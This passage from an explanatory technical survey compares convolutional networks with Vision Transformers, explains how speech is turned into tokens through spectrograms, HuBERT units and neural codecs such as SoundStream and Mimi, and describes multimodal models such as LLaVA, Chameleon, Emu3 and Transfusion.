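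Touvron and colleagues think the convolutional teacher probably passes on its inductive bias through its labels, though they consider this hard to establish formally. If they are right, DeiT still relied on assumptions about images, which it got from the teacher and from augmentation, since a person decided which alterations should leave a picture's label unchanged. Such assumptions can replace much of the data without being part of the network's design.

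### A modernised convolutional network

If better training methods could make a Vision Transformer work well with little data, old methods might also have held back the older ResNets. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started from ResNet-50, a standard 2015 network that scored 76.1% on ImageNet. They raised its score to 78.8% without changing the network by training it for 300 passes through the data instead of 90, with augmentation and an optimiser typical of Vision Transformers.

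They then altered the design one step at a time, borrowing choices from Transformers but never adding attention:

- Redistributing the layers and replacing the first one with non-overlapping 4-by-4 patches brought accuracy to 79.5%.
- Filtering each channel (each of the numbers stored at a position) separately, in a wider network, brought it to 80.5%. Separate layers then mix the channels at each position, much as a Transformer alternates between attention and its feed-forward network.
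- Expanding and shrinking the vectors inside each block, as a Transformer does, and enlarging the filters from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 added only 0.1 points in total.
- Removing most of the nonlinear steps and normalisation layers, and changing the type of normalisation, brought accuracy to 81.5%.
- Shrinking the image in separate layers between stages brought it to 82.0%.

The result was ConvNeXt, whose closest Transformer rival, Swin-T, scored 81.3% with the same number of operations. Swin computes attention only within small windows and shrinks the image in stages, so it shares some of convolution's assumptions. A comparison with the plain Vision Transformer therefore matters more here. Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXts that keep the same grid size throughout, as a Vision Transformer does, and matched them to Vision Transformers in parameters and operations. ConvNeXt scored 79.7% to the Transformer's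 79.8% at the smallest size and 82.0% to 81.8% at the middle size, and both scored 82.6% at the largest.

ConvNeXt also remained competitive with Transformers when trained on more data. After pretraining on about 14 million images, ConvNeXt-L reached 87.5% accuracy with 198 million parameters, while a Vision Transformer with 305 million reached 86.8%. Liu and colleagues found a similar result in object detection, where ConvNeXt-B scored 54.0 and the equivalent Swin scored 53.0. Attention was evidently not necessary for this accuracy, but 14 million images is far fewer than the 303 million used for the Vision Transformer's best results in 2020.

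### Matching the largest budgets

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) filled that gap in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* using NFNets, convolutional networks from 2021. They pretrained the NFNets on JFT-4B, an enlarged version of Google's collection with about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on TPU-v4 chips. To compare compute, they timed three published Vision Transformers on the same chips and estimated how much compute their pretraining would have taken.

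| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | TPU-v4 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

An extra augmentation technique during fine-tuning raised the NFNet to 90.4%. When Smith and colleagues plotted its loss against computation on logarithmic axes, the loss fell along a straight line, as it does for language models. The best strategy was to increase model size and training length at the same rate. They concluded that there is no strong evidence that pretrained Vision Transformers have an advantage in a fair evaluation, and attributed the common belief in such an advantage to comparisons with old ResNets.

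Their own comparison is not perfectly even. The Transformers were trained on JFT-3B, a somewhat smaller collection, and tuned by other teams. The NFNets were optimised for TPU-v4 chips and run less well on other hardware. Accuracy near 90% on ImageNet also leaves little room to see differences. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that convolutional networks stop improving when trained on web-scale data.

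### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Small differences between architectures are hard to detect when training data, training recipe and image resolution have larger effects. Switching the training data from ImageNet to JFT-300M improved ViT-Large by 10.6 points. Changing the training recipe improved ViT-Base by 5.2 points and ResNet-50 by 2.7. Fine-tuning DeiT-B on 384-pixel images instead of 224-pixel ones added 1.3 points. When Liu and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues held most of these factors equal, convolutional networks and Vision Transformers differed by 0 to 1.1 points.

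A fair test needs the same pretraining images and labels, the same image size, the same number of passes over the data, equivalent augmentation, and either the same teacher model or none. The convolutional network should also be about as recent as the Transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues matched the data and the computation, but their ResNets were an older design, and they had not yet found the augmentation that later improved both architectures.

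Comparing networks under identical training settings can still be unfair. DeiT-B scored 81.8% with the optimiser AdamW and 74.5% with SGD, the usual optimiser for ResNets. For the ResNets that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested, changing from SGD to Adam, which is related to AdamW, made less than a point of difference. A researcher who used SGD for both designs would see convolution win convincingly, but mostly because of the optimiser. Tuning each network separately, with the same effort, gives a fairer comparison.

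A fair comparison also requires a common measure of computation. A model's parameter count is a poor guide to the number of operations it performs, which is in turn a poor guide to its running time on a real chip. Operation counts can also follow different conventions, as the next comparison shows.

### DINOv3 and its convolutional students

In the most informative recent comparison, *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta trained a Vision Transformer with about 7 billion parameters on unlabeled images. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that the collection contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues then distilled the model into smaller Vision Transformers and ConvNeXts, so the two types of student can be compared after learning from the same teacher.

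The table shows results on 512-pixel images, with the students frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top. The last row shows results for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category, and its score measures overlap with the correct regions.

| Test | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-L | ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 86M | 89M | 300M | 198M |
| ImageNet with corrected labels | 89.3 | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
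| Drawings and other renditions | 76.7 | 78.2 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| ObjectNet, deliberately hard photographs | 64.1 | 61.3 | 74.8 | 65.2 |
| Segmentation on ADE20K | 51.8 | 46.3 | 54.9 | 47.8 |

At the base size, the two students perform equally well on ordinary photographs, and each wins one of the two harder classification tests. The Transformer is clearly ahead on segmentation. At the larger size, the Transformer leads on every test, though it has 50% more parameters than the convolutional network.

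The teacher is a Transformer, which may favour students with the same structure, just as DeiT's convolutional teachers may have passed on their own biases. ConvNeXt's final output also has one vector for every 32-by-32-pixel region, while the Vision Transformer's has one for every 16-by-16 region, which probably explains part of ConvNeXt's lower segmentation score. But training affected that score more than design did. An ordinary ConvNeXt-B trained on labelled images scored 26.5 on the same test. Distillation improved it by 19.8 points, and replacing the distilled model with a ViT-B would add another 5.5.

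Siméoni and colleagues describe the ConvNeXts as highly efficient and list 20 billion operations per 256-pixel image for ConvNeXt-B against 47 billion for ViT-B. Most of that gap appears to come from a difference in counting. The ViT-B figure seems to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, while the ConvNeXt-B figure counts them as one. Liu and colleagues give 15.4 billion for ConvNeXt-B and 17.6 billion for ViT-B at 224 pixels, which scales to about 20 and 23 billion at 256. When operations are counted the same way, ConvNeXt-B uses about 15% fewer than ViT-B at 256 pixels and 25% fewer at 512, because attention requires more computation as the number of tokens grows.

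Other researchers have since found the opposite ranking with the same pretrained networks. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), ConvNeXt-B classified chest X-rays better than ViT-B when all weights were fine-tuned, and in five of six comparisons when only a small set of added weights was trained. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) used DINOv3 networks to find changes between satellite photographs, and the large ConvNeXt did better than the Vision Transformers, including ones pretrained on satellite images. The better design seems to depend on the task and on how much of the network developers retrain for it.

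For general segmentation, *LUMA* (2026) recommends a Vision Transformer for its accuracy on new data and its speed, but finds that the pretraining objective affects results most. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports a similar result from Conwell and colleagues, who found in 2024 that convolutional networks and Vision Transformers predict activity in the human visual cortex about equally well under matched training, and that the training objective and the images matter more.

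### Where convolution is still preferred

Scientific and medical datasets often contain only thousands of images, and convolution's assumptions still help at that scale. *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation* (2026) trained networks from scratch to classify embryos. A ConvNeXt with 9.1 million parameters reached 89.9%, and a Vision Transformer with 86.6 million reached 84.8%. The two used different training recipes, so tuning may explain part of the gap. Still, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) cites several medical studies in which small Transformers also trail fine-tuned convolutional networks.

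Convolutional networks sometimes outperform Transformers even after pretraining. *InGuard* (2026) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks to detect unsafe images from an image generator's latents. With 50,000 training images, the ConvNeXts scored 91 to 92% and the Vision Transformers about 85% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Distillation then added five to six points to the Transformers' scores and about one to the ConvNeXts', consistent with DeiT's findings on ImageNet.

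Many developers choose a compromise between the two. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) finds that hybrids with some convolution outperform a plain ViT-Base when data are limited. For microscope images of cells, *IFC-SSL-Bench* (2026) got its best results with ConvNeXt, but recommends either ConvNeXt or a small Vision Transformer over classical ResNets. A small dataset is therefore no longer reason enough to avoid Transformers, if the network is small and the training suits it.

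Convolutional networks also keep an advantage on small devices. Siméoni and colleagues note that some chips are built for convolution, and that engineers have well-understood ways to store a convolutional network's weights with fewer bits, which is often harder with Transformers. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) uses DINOv3 ConvNeXts for this reason, to detect faked media on cameras and other sensors.

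### Did accuracy decide it?

The case that Transformers beat convolutional networks on accuracy is strongest for 2020. A laboratory with hundreds of millions of images could match a ResNet's accuracy with a Vision Transformer that used a fraction of the computation. That was a good reason to switch from the convolutional networks in common use at the time, and DeiT soon made switching practical for laboratories that had only ImageNet.

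Accuracy explains less of the later preference for Transformers. ConvNeXt had matched the Vision Transformer's accuracy by 2022, and NFNets had done so at scale by 2023, but developers of the largest vision models did not return to convolution. Meta built DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter teacher as a Transformer and used ConvNeXt only for compact students. Nobody in these studies trained a convolutional network of that size in the same way, so Transformers may still have a real advantage at the largest scale.

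The rival explanation is that Transformers won because the same network, code and hardware were already used for text. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design close to the language version partly to reuse its efficient software almost unchanged, and they copied the dimensions of two of their three models from BERT, a Google language model. Smith and colleagues saw no advantage in accuracy, but they did see a practical advantage in using similar components for several modalities. LUMA's recommendation of the Vision Transformer also assumes the use of FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention that works for any token sequence.

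Hardware is the weakest part of this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a graphics processor handled 320 images a second with a ConvNeXt and 302 with a Vision Transformer of the same size, so convolution was not slower on existing chips. Unusual forms of attention were. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried a ResNet with attention along rows and columns, which was reasonably accurate for its operation count but extremely slow on Google's chips. Hardware may therefore be a better explanation for the plain Transformer's success over more elaborate attention designs than for the decline of convolution.

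Tokens also gave Vision Transformers an advantage beyond classification accuracy. Siméoni and colleagues point out that the patch design made the models easy to train by hiding parts of an image and predicting them, as language models do with words. They also note that many systems that combine images with text or control robots now take a pretrained Transformer's patch vectors as input. This convenience, on top of roughly equal accuracy, is the more likely reason Transformers kept their lead after 2022, although no experiment has tested why developers chose them.

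## How is speech turned into tokens?

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, called samples, that a microphone takes thousands of times a second. Speech recognisers commonly use 16,000 samples a second and speech generators 24,000, while a second of spoken English takes only three or four text tokens (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024, *Moshi*). If every sample were a token, a 30-second clip at the lower rate would contain 480,000 tokens, and each attention head would compute 230 billion scores per layer. Software therefore shortens the signal before it reaches the Transformer. The information discarded in this step determines whether the Transformer can transcribe speech, produce it, or both.

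### Spectrograms

A spectrogram is a grid of numbers that gives a sound's energy at each pitch over time. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which takes a spectrogram as input. To make the spectrogram, Whisper's software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over a 25-millisecond window, takes the logarithm, and repeats this every 10 milliseconds. The bands are narrower at low pitches, where human hearing is more precise.

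Whisper processes 30 seconds of audio at a time. It converts the 480,000 samples into 3,000 frames of 80 numbers each, then passes them through two small convolutional layers. The second layer moves two frames at a time, which leaves 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. These vectors are the continuous tokens that an ordinary Transformer takes as input. Its encoder processes them, and its decoder generates the transcript.

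The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, or *AST* (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021), instead treats the spectrogram as a picture. It cuts the spectrogram of a ten-second clip into about 1,200 overlapping patches of 16 by 16 values and classifies the sounds in the clip. The network is so similar to a Vision Transformer that its training could start from weights trained on photographs. On AudioSet, a collection of 2 million labelled clips, starting from those weights raised the score from 0.366 to 0.459, where 1 is perfect. When the network was trained on about 1% of the clips, it raised the score from 0.148 to 0.347.

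Square patches are an odd choice for sound because they split each moment across several tokens. Without weights pretrained on photographs, strips that covered all frequencies for two frames did slightly better than squares (0.154 against 0.143). Gong and colleagues kept the squares because nobody had pretrained an image model on strips.

### Units learned from speech alone

Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio. Other methods learn from audio alone, by hiding parts of it and training a network to fill them in. One of them, wav2vec 2.0 (Facebook, 2020), trains the network to choose the correct content for a hidden stretch from a set that includes wrong answers sampled elsewhere. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaced this choice with a simpler prediction task.

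HuBERT first needs labels to predict. Hsu and colleagues computed 39 numbers describing the spectrum of each 20-millisecond frame, then sorted the frames into 100 groups with k-means, which assigns each frame to the nearest of 100 centres, moves each centre to the average of its frames, and repeats both steps. Each frame's label is its group number.

Seven convolutional layers then turn the waveform into 50 vectors a second, one for each frame. The training software picks 8% of the frames at random and hides ten frames starting from each, which covers more than half of the recording. A Transformer predicts the labels of the hidden frames from the rest. After this first round, Hsu and colleagues sorted the frames again, into 500 groups based on vectors from a middle layer of the trained network, and trained a new network on these better labels. The first labels can be crude as long as they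 are consistent, because the network learns from patterns in their order.

After training, the group numbers can serve as discrete tokens. They mostly preserve the words, because predicting a hidden stretch depends on knowing which speech sounds are likely to come next. A few hundred groups can capture little of the difference between voices, and the training task doesn't reward keeping the detail needed to rebuild the sound.

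In *AudioLM*, Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022) measured what such tokens retain. They took 25 tokens a second from w2v-BERT, a related Google model, and used another network to generate new audio from them. A speech recogniser got 6.0% of the words in the new audio wrong, compared with 2.5% in the originals. A classifier that could tell 291 speakers apart identified the original speaker only 3.2% of the time. Rhythm and intonation varied only slightly between versions, so the tokens keep some of the delivery as well as the words. Researchers call them semantic tokens, although they represent speech sounds more directly than meaning.

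### Neural audio codecs

A codec is a program that compresses a signal and restores it. A neural audio codec learns to do both, as the VQ-VAE does for images. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) turns each second of audio from 24,000 samples into 75 frames, each a vector. At its target of 6,000 bits per second, each frame gets 80 bits, so a single codebook would need $2^{80}$ entries, about a million billion billion.

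Their solution was residual vector quantisation, which uses several small codebooks in turn. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the frame's vector. Subtracting that entry leaves a remainder, the residual, and the second codebook supplies the entry nearest to the residual. Starting from $r_0 = z$, the encoder's output, step $i$ is

$$k_i = \arg\min_j \lVert r_{i-1} - e^{(i)}_j \rVert^2, \qquad r_i = r_{i-1} - e^{(i)}_{k_i}$$

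where $e^{(i)}_j$ is entry $j$ of codebook $i$. The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. Here is an example with three codebooks and a frame of two numbers:

| Codebook | Vector to match | Nearest entry | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7.3, 4.6) | (8, 4) | (−0.7, 0.6) |
| 2 | (−0.7, 0.6) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.2, 0.1) |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

The three entries add up to (7.3, 4.5), close to the original, and the frame becomes three tokens. SoundStream uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries in this setting. An index into 1,024 entries takes 10 bits, so the bit rate is

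$$75 \times 8 \times \log_2 1024 = 6{,}000 \text{ bits per second}$$

The eight codebooks contain 8,192 vectors in total, and choosing one from each gives $1024^8 = 2^{80}$ possible combinations. At 16 bits per sample, the original recording takes 384,000 bits a second, 64 times as many as the tokens.

Zeghidour and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks at random during training, so one model could run at anywhere from 3,000 to 18,000 bits a second. Later codebooks add finer detail. Listeners preferred the model at 3,000 bits a second to Opus, a widely used conventional codec, at 12,000. Meta's EnCodec (2022) and the Descript Audio Codec (2023) also use residual quantisation, and *WaveRVQ* (2026) describes all three codecs as still widely used.

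These codecs produce many tokens. Défossez and colleagues at the French laboratory Kyutai designed the codec Mimi to produce fewer by making each frame longer.

| | SoundStream | Mimi |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 75 | 12.5 |
| Samples per frame | 320 | 1,920 |
| Codebooks | 8 | 8 |
| Entries per codebook | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Bits per second | 6,000 | 1,100 |
| Tokens per second | 600 | 100 |
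| Tokens in 30 seconds | 18,000 | 3,000 |

Twenty listeners gave speech rebuilt from Mimi's tokens 81 points out of 100 for similarity to the original, and gave an unlabelled copy of the original 91. But Mimi uses 100 tokens a second, about 30 times as many as the text of the same speech would take.

### Meaning against sound quality

Borsos and colleagues trained a Transformer on SoundStream's tokens alone and had it continue a recording. The continuation kept the speaker's voice and the acoustics of the room, but the words were often close to babble. Codec tokens, which researchers call acoustic tokens, are a poor guide to which speech sound is present. Borsos and colleagues tested this with pairs such as "bit" and "bet", checking whether one recording of "bit" was closer to another "bit" than to a "bet" by the same speaker. They compared the two kinds of token at 6,000 bits a second, so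 that neither could carry more information than the other.

| Tokens | Errors on similar sounds | Quality of rebuilt audio |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic (w2v-BERT) | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| Acoustic (SoundStream) | 17.8% | 3.9 |

The quality score is an automatic estimate, and higher is better. Since the bit rates are equal, the difference must come from what information each encoder learned to keep.

Défossez and colleagues tried to capture both phonetic content and sound quality with one codec, Mimi. During training, they pushed the output of its first codebook towards the vectors of WavLM, a self-supervised model similar to HuBERT. Errors in telling similar sounds apart fell from 23.3% to 6.5%, but listeners' ratings also fell, from 65.9 to 57.8. In residual quantisation, later codebooks encode what the first leaves out, so training the first to capture phonetics makes it harder for the rest to reproduce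 the sound. The researchers then placed the first codebook in parallel with a chain of the other seven, with the decoder adding the two results. This raised the rating to 64.0, with an error rate of 8.1%.

Défossez and colleagues later raised Mimi's rating from listeners further, from 58.8 to 81.0, by dropping the training losses that compare the rebuilt audio with the original and keeping only those based on a discriminator. An automatic quality score fell from 2.82 to 1.84 with the same change, which is a reason to be careful with codec comparisons that have no human listeners.

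### How AudioLM and Moshi order the tokens

A Transformer that predicts one token at a time needs an order for the several tokens in each frame. AudioLM first generates the semantic tokens for the whole passage, at 25 a second. A second Transformer then generates the tokens from the first four SoundStream codebooks, at 200 a second, and a third generates the tokens from the remaining eight, at 400 a second. The third works on three-second chunks because fine detail depends little on distant context.

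This order fixed the babbling. Given three seconds of an unfamiliar speaker, AudioLM continued in a voice that the classifier matched to that speaker 92.6% of the time. Human raters trying to tell its continuations from real recordings were right 51.2% of the time, no better than guessing. But AudioLM cannot produce any sound until it has planned the whole passage, so it can't be used for live conversation.

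Moshi, Kyutai's spoken dialogue model, generates its output frame by frame. A 7-billion-parameter Transformer, originally a text model, runs once per frame. Its input is the sum of the embeddings of all the tokens in the previous frame, and its output is a single vector that summarises the conversation so far. A smaller, six-layer Transformer then uses this vector to predict the new frame's tokens one after another. Five minutes of audio take 3,750 steps of the larger Transformer, but would take 30,000 if Mimi's tokens were arranged in a single sequence.

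Within each frame, the order is:

1. one text token for the words Moshi is speaking, which is padding about 65% of the time because text is so much sparser than audio
2. one semantic token
3. seven acoustic tokens, which belong to the previous frame
4. eight more audio tokens for the user's voice, taken from the microphone

Because the user's voice has its own tokens, Moshi can process an interruption while it is speaking. Delaying the acoustic tokens adds 80 milliseconds, but it lets the large Transformer use each semantic token before the matching acoustic tokens are generated. With the delay, the generated speech made more sense, as measured by how well a separate text model could predict its transcript. Adding the text token helped more, raising Moshi's accuracy on one set of spoken questions from 21.0% to 62.3%.

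Moshi's design transcribes speech if the text runs behind the audio, and reads text aloud if the text runs ahead. Developers have also adapted Moshi to other languages. *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026) replaced the text tokenizer to build a Hindi version, but kept Mimi unchanged because it reconstructed Hindi speech well enough.

### The return to continuous tokens

With a residual codec, better sound requires more codebooks, and each one adds another prediction to every frame. *Continuous Audio Language Models* (Rouard, Orsini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by predicting an autoencoder's latents instead. The large Transformer outputs a context vector, and a small network uses it to turn random noise into the next latent. The small network needs only one step and, for speech, runs up to 12 times faster than the small Transformer that would generate codec tokens. That figure excludes the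 large Transformer, which still has to run for every frame.

With continuous tokens, small errors can build up over a long recording because each generated latent becomes input for the next, whereas a codebook always returns an exact entry. Rouard and colleagues add noise to the earlier latents during training, which makes the large Transformer rely on their coarse structure. A second, smaller Transformer uses the last ten latents, without added noise, to supply the detail. The method works in models as small as Pocket TTS, a text-to-speech model with 100 million parameters that runs in real time on an ordinary processor, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page.

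Microsoft's VibeVoice shortens the token sequence the most, to 7.5 continuous tokens a second, or about two speech tokens for each text token (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *VibeVoice Technical Report*). Ninety minutes of speech takes 40,500 tokens, which fits within the model's limit of about 65,000. At EnCodec's 600 tokens a second, the same speech would take 3.2 million.

Peng and colleagues write that their tokenizer performs comparably to EnCodec. It scored better on two automatic measures of quality but worse on a third, which estimates intelligibility (0.83 against 0.94). On short English sentences, the 1.5-billion-parameter VibeVoice made more word errors than Spark TTS, which uses 50 tokens a second (3.0% against 2.0%). On long dialogues, 24 listeners rated the larger VibeVoice slightly above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.76 against 3.66 out of 5), but the test used only eight scripts.

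Continuous tokens shorten the sequence, but capturing meaning still conflicts with preserving sound quality. VibeVoice has a second tokenizer, trained on transcription, to supply the linguistic content. Rouard and colleagues train their speech autoencoder to match WavLM's vectors, a method also used for Mimi.

*Generative Audio Language Modeling with Continuous-valued Tokens and Masked Next-Token Prediction* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also found an advantage for continuous tokens in sounds other than speech. Its model came 41% closer to the statistics of real recordings than AudioGen, a somewhat larger model that uses discrete tokens.

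Developers have not settled on one method. *AudioCALM* (2026) and *CuteTTS* (2026) generate continuous latents. *AudioCALM* does this with flow matching and a network that began as a text model. *HybridCodec* (2026) combines discrete tokens with continuous residuals, and *WaveRVQ* (November 2026) keeps residual quantisation but applies it directly to the waveform.

### Speech recognition still uses convolution

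The plain Transformer has not become the standard architecture for speech recognition. Google's Conformer, from 2020, adds a convolution along the time axis to each Transformer layer. The convolution picks up local patterns, such as the change from one speech sound to the next.

The best evidence on current systems is the public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), with results updated to 27 March 2026. Of the ten most accurate systems on short English recordings, seven encoded the audio with a Conformer or a faster variant of it, one used a custom encoder, and two came from companies that did not disclose theirs. The top system, from Cohere, got 5.4% of words wrong, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3. Among systems that use a Transformer to produce the text, those with Conformer encoders ran almost four times as fast as those with Whisper's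 encoder.

The systems differ in training data and size, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Mistral's Voxtral, which uses a fine-tuned Whisper encoder, was the most accurate open system on five other European languages. Srivastav and colleagues say Whisper's encoder remains popular because it was trained on a large multilingual dataset.

The part that writes the transcript has changed more. Six of the seven leading Conformer systems pass the encoded audio to a Transformer decoder, and in five of those six the decoder is a language model already trained on text. Speech generators such as Moshi and VibeVoice also use a Transformer for the main sequence, and the codec or autoencoder that supplies its tokens uses convolution.

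## How does one network read and write text, images and sound?

Once images and speech are converted into tokens, a Transformer can process them in the same sequence as words. Developers build such models in two ways. In late fusion, they attach a trained image or sound encoder to an existing language model. In native multimodal pretraining, they train one network from scratch on several modalities together. Either kind of model can answer questions about a picture. To generate pictures as well, it must either predict discrete tokens, as it does for words, or turn noise into continuous tokens.

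### Late fusion

*EIM* names ClipCap as the earliest combination of CLIP with a language model. ClipCap passed CLIP's image features through a small network into GPT-2, which wrote a caption. LLaVA, from 2023, is the best-known later example. CLIP's encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors $v_i$, and a learned matrix $W$ converts each one to the width of the language model's embeddings:

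$$h_i = W v_i$$

The language model then processes the vectors $h_i$ alongside the words of the question. Training has two stages. The first adjusts only $W$, using about 600,000 captioned images, and the second adjusts both $W$ and the language model, using about 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The image encoder stays fixed throughout. The two stages use very little data compared with pretraining, but it is enough because most of the weights were already trained.

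Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* that late fusion is still the dominant approach. They object that the image encoder and the language model learned from different data with different objectives. If CLIP drops a detail of an image because its training didn't reward keeping it, the language model can't recover that detail.

A second difficulty is the number of tokens, since a large image or a video can fill most of the sequence. DeepMind's 2021 Perceiver addressed this with a Transformer for any kind of data, with no parts specific to images or sound. A small set of learned vectors supplies the queries, and the input supplies only keys and values. With 512 such vectors and the 50,176 pixels of a small photograph, each attention head computes 26 million scores instead of 2.5 billion. The rest of the network works mainly on the 512 vectors.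 The Perceiver classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a ResNet-50 without using two-dimensional convolutions. A follow-up, Perceiver IO, added output queries so that the same design could produce outputs of any size. Later models mostly use the idea as a component. Flamingo, DeepMind's 2022 late-fusion model, used a similar module to reduce each image to 64 vectors for its language model.

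### Training everything from scratch

Late fusion could be popular because a separate image encoder is a better design, or only because it lets developers reuse trained parts. Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* by training 457 models with no pretrained parts. Their late-fusion models had an image encoder in front of the main Transformer, while their early-fusion models used a single matrix to convert raw 14-pixel patches into tokens. Both kinds processed text and images but produced only text, and most had between 0.3 billion and 4 billion parameters.

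The separate encoder brought no advantage. For both designs, the lowest loss achievable with computation $C$ fell in proportion to about $C^{-0.049}$, so doubling the computation lowered it by about 3%. Early fusion performed slightly better than late fusion in small models and matched it in larger ones. It also trained faster, used less memory, and needed fewer parameters for the same amount of computation. After fine-tuning, a 1.5-billion-parameter early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on five sets of questions about images, compared with 46.8% for its late-fusion counterpart.

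Shukor and colleagues compared native training with training that started from a language model already trained on over 2 trillion tokens. The native model caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens, but it might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with images. They conclude that native training could be more efficient when the language model's training is counted. But late fusion remains cheaper for a developer who can download a good language model for free.

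The experiments used images of 224 by 224 pixels. Higher resolution would add many more tokens to an early-fusion model, and Shukor and colleagues expect that the model would then need methods like those that let language models handle long texts.

### Images as words

Chameleon, the 2024 model from Meta whose tokenizer struggled with small text, adds its 8,192 image codes to the vocabulary of a language model. A sequence can then contain words and image codes in any order, and a single loss covers both:

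$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_i \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_i$ can be a word fragment or an image code. To generate a picture, the network outputs a start-of-image marker and then 1,024 image codes, one at a time. The tokenizer's decoder turns the codes into pixels.

The design is simple, but training it proved unstable. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 102 and 101, and nothing in the loss stops all the scores from drifting upwards together. Chameleon's developers found that mixing modalities made this worse. Text and images share every weight but differ in how predictable they are, and training can give either one a little more influence by enlarging its vectors. Late in training, the numbers become too large for 16-bit arithmetic to represent precisely, and the loss suddenly shoots up.

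*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chameleon's remedies for instability. Query-key normalisation rescales queries and keys before multiplying them, which limits the attention scores. Chameleon also normalises after the attention and feed-forward steps, adds a small loss that penalises a large softmax denominator to discourage the scores from drifting, and uses a lower learning rate. When Zhou and colleagues left these measures out, the instability returned.

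The remedies also make the model worse at predicting text. In a comparison of models with 0.76 billion parameters, the standard recipe for Meta's Llama 2 language model had a perplexity of 10.1 on web text. Chameleon's changes for stability raised it to 11.0 before the model had processed any images, and adding image tokens raised it to 11.8. Query-key normalisation has become popular on its own, and Shukor and colleagues used it in their models.

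*Emu3* (2024), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, applies the same method to text, images and video. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch. Its tokenizer turns one image or four video frames, at 512 by 512 pixels, into 4,096 codes from a list of 32,768. Because an image takes up many more tokens than its caption, the developers gave each visual token half the weight of a text token in the loss. People who compared pictures made from 100 prompts preferred Emu3 to SDXL, a leading open image generator at the time, and rated it about level with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The developers fine-tuned the model separately for generating images and for answering questions about them, so these results don't show that a single set of weights can do both well.

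Generating codes one at a time is slow because each code requires a full pass through the network. The successor, *Emu3.5* (2025), has 34 billion parameters and a tokenizer that needs a quarter as many codes per image, but a picture 1,024 pixels on a side still takes 4,096. After the main training, a short stage teaches the network to predict an image's codes in parallel, using information from the whole image, which makes generation about 20 times faster. Developers can also replace the standard decoder with one that removes noise, which doubles the resolution and sharpens faces and lettering. These additions make the model somewhat more like the rival method.

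Emu3.5 trained on about 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos. Its developers call it a native multimodal model, but its weights started from Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, so its results can't show what a network learns from multimodal data alone.

### One network with two losses

Chunting Zhou worked on both Chameleon and Transfusion. In VentureBeat's *Meta's Transfusion model handles text and images in a single architecture*, she says that discrete image tokens are an information bottleneck and that good image tokenizers are very hard to train. Transfusion therefore represents images as continuous latents. It trains one Transformer with a next-token prediction loss on text and a diffusion loss on images.

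In diffusion training, software mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network estimates the noise from the mixture $x_t$:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \text{context}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate, $t$ indicates how much noise there is, and the context is everything earlier in the sequence, such as a caption. The total loss is a weighted sum,

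$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda L_{\text{diff}}$$

with $\lambda = 5$. Every training step computes both terms and adjusts the same weights.

Zhou and colleagues suggested replacing diffusion with flow matching, and Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, did so. Flow matching draws a straight line from the noise to the image. For a point a fraction $t$ of the way along it,

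$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,z_0$$

and the direction from noise to image is $z_0 - \epsilon$ everywhere on the line. The network learns to predict that direction $v_\theta$:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{context}) - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + 3\,L_{\text{flow}}$$

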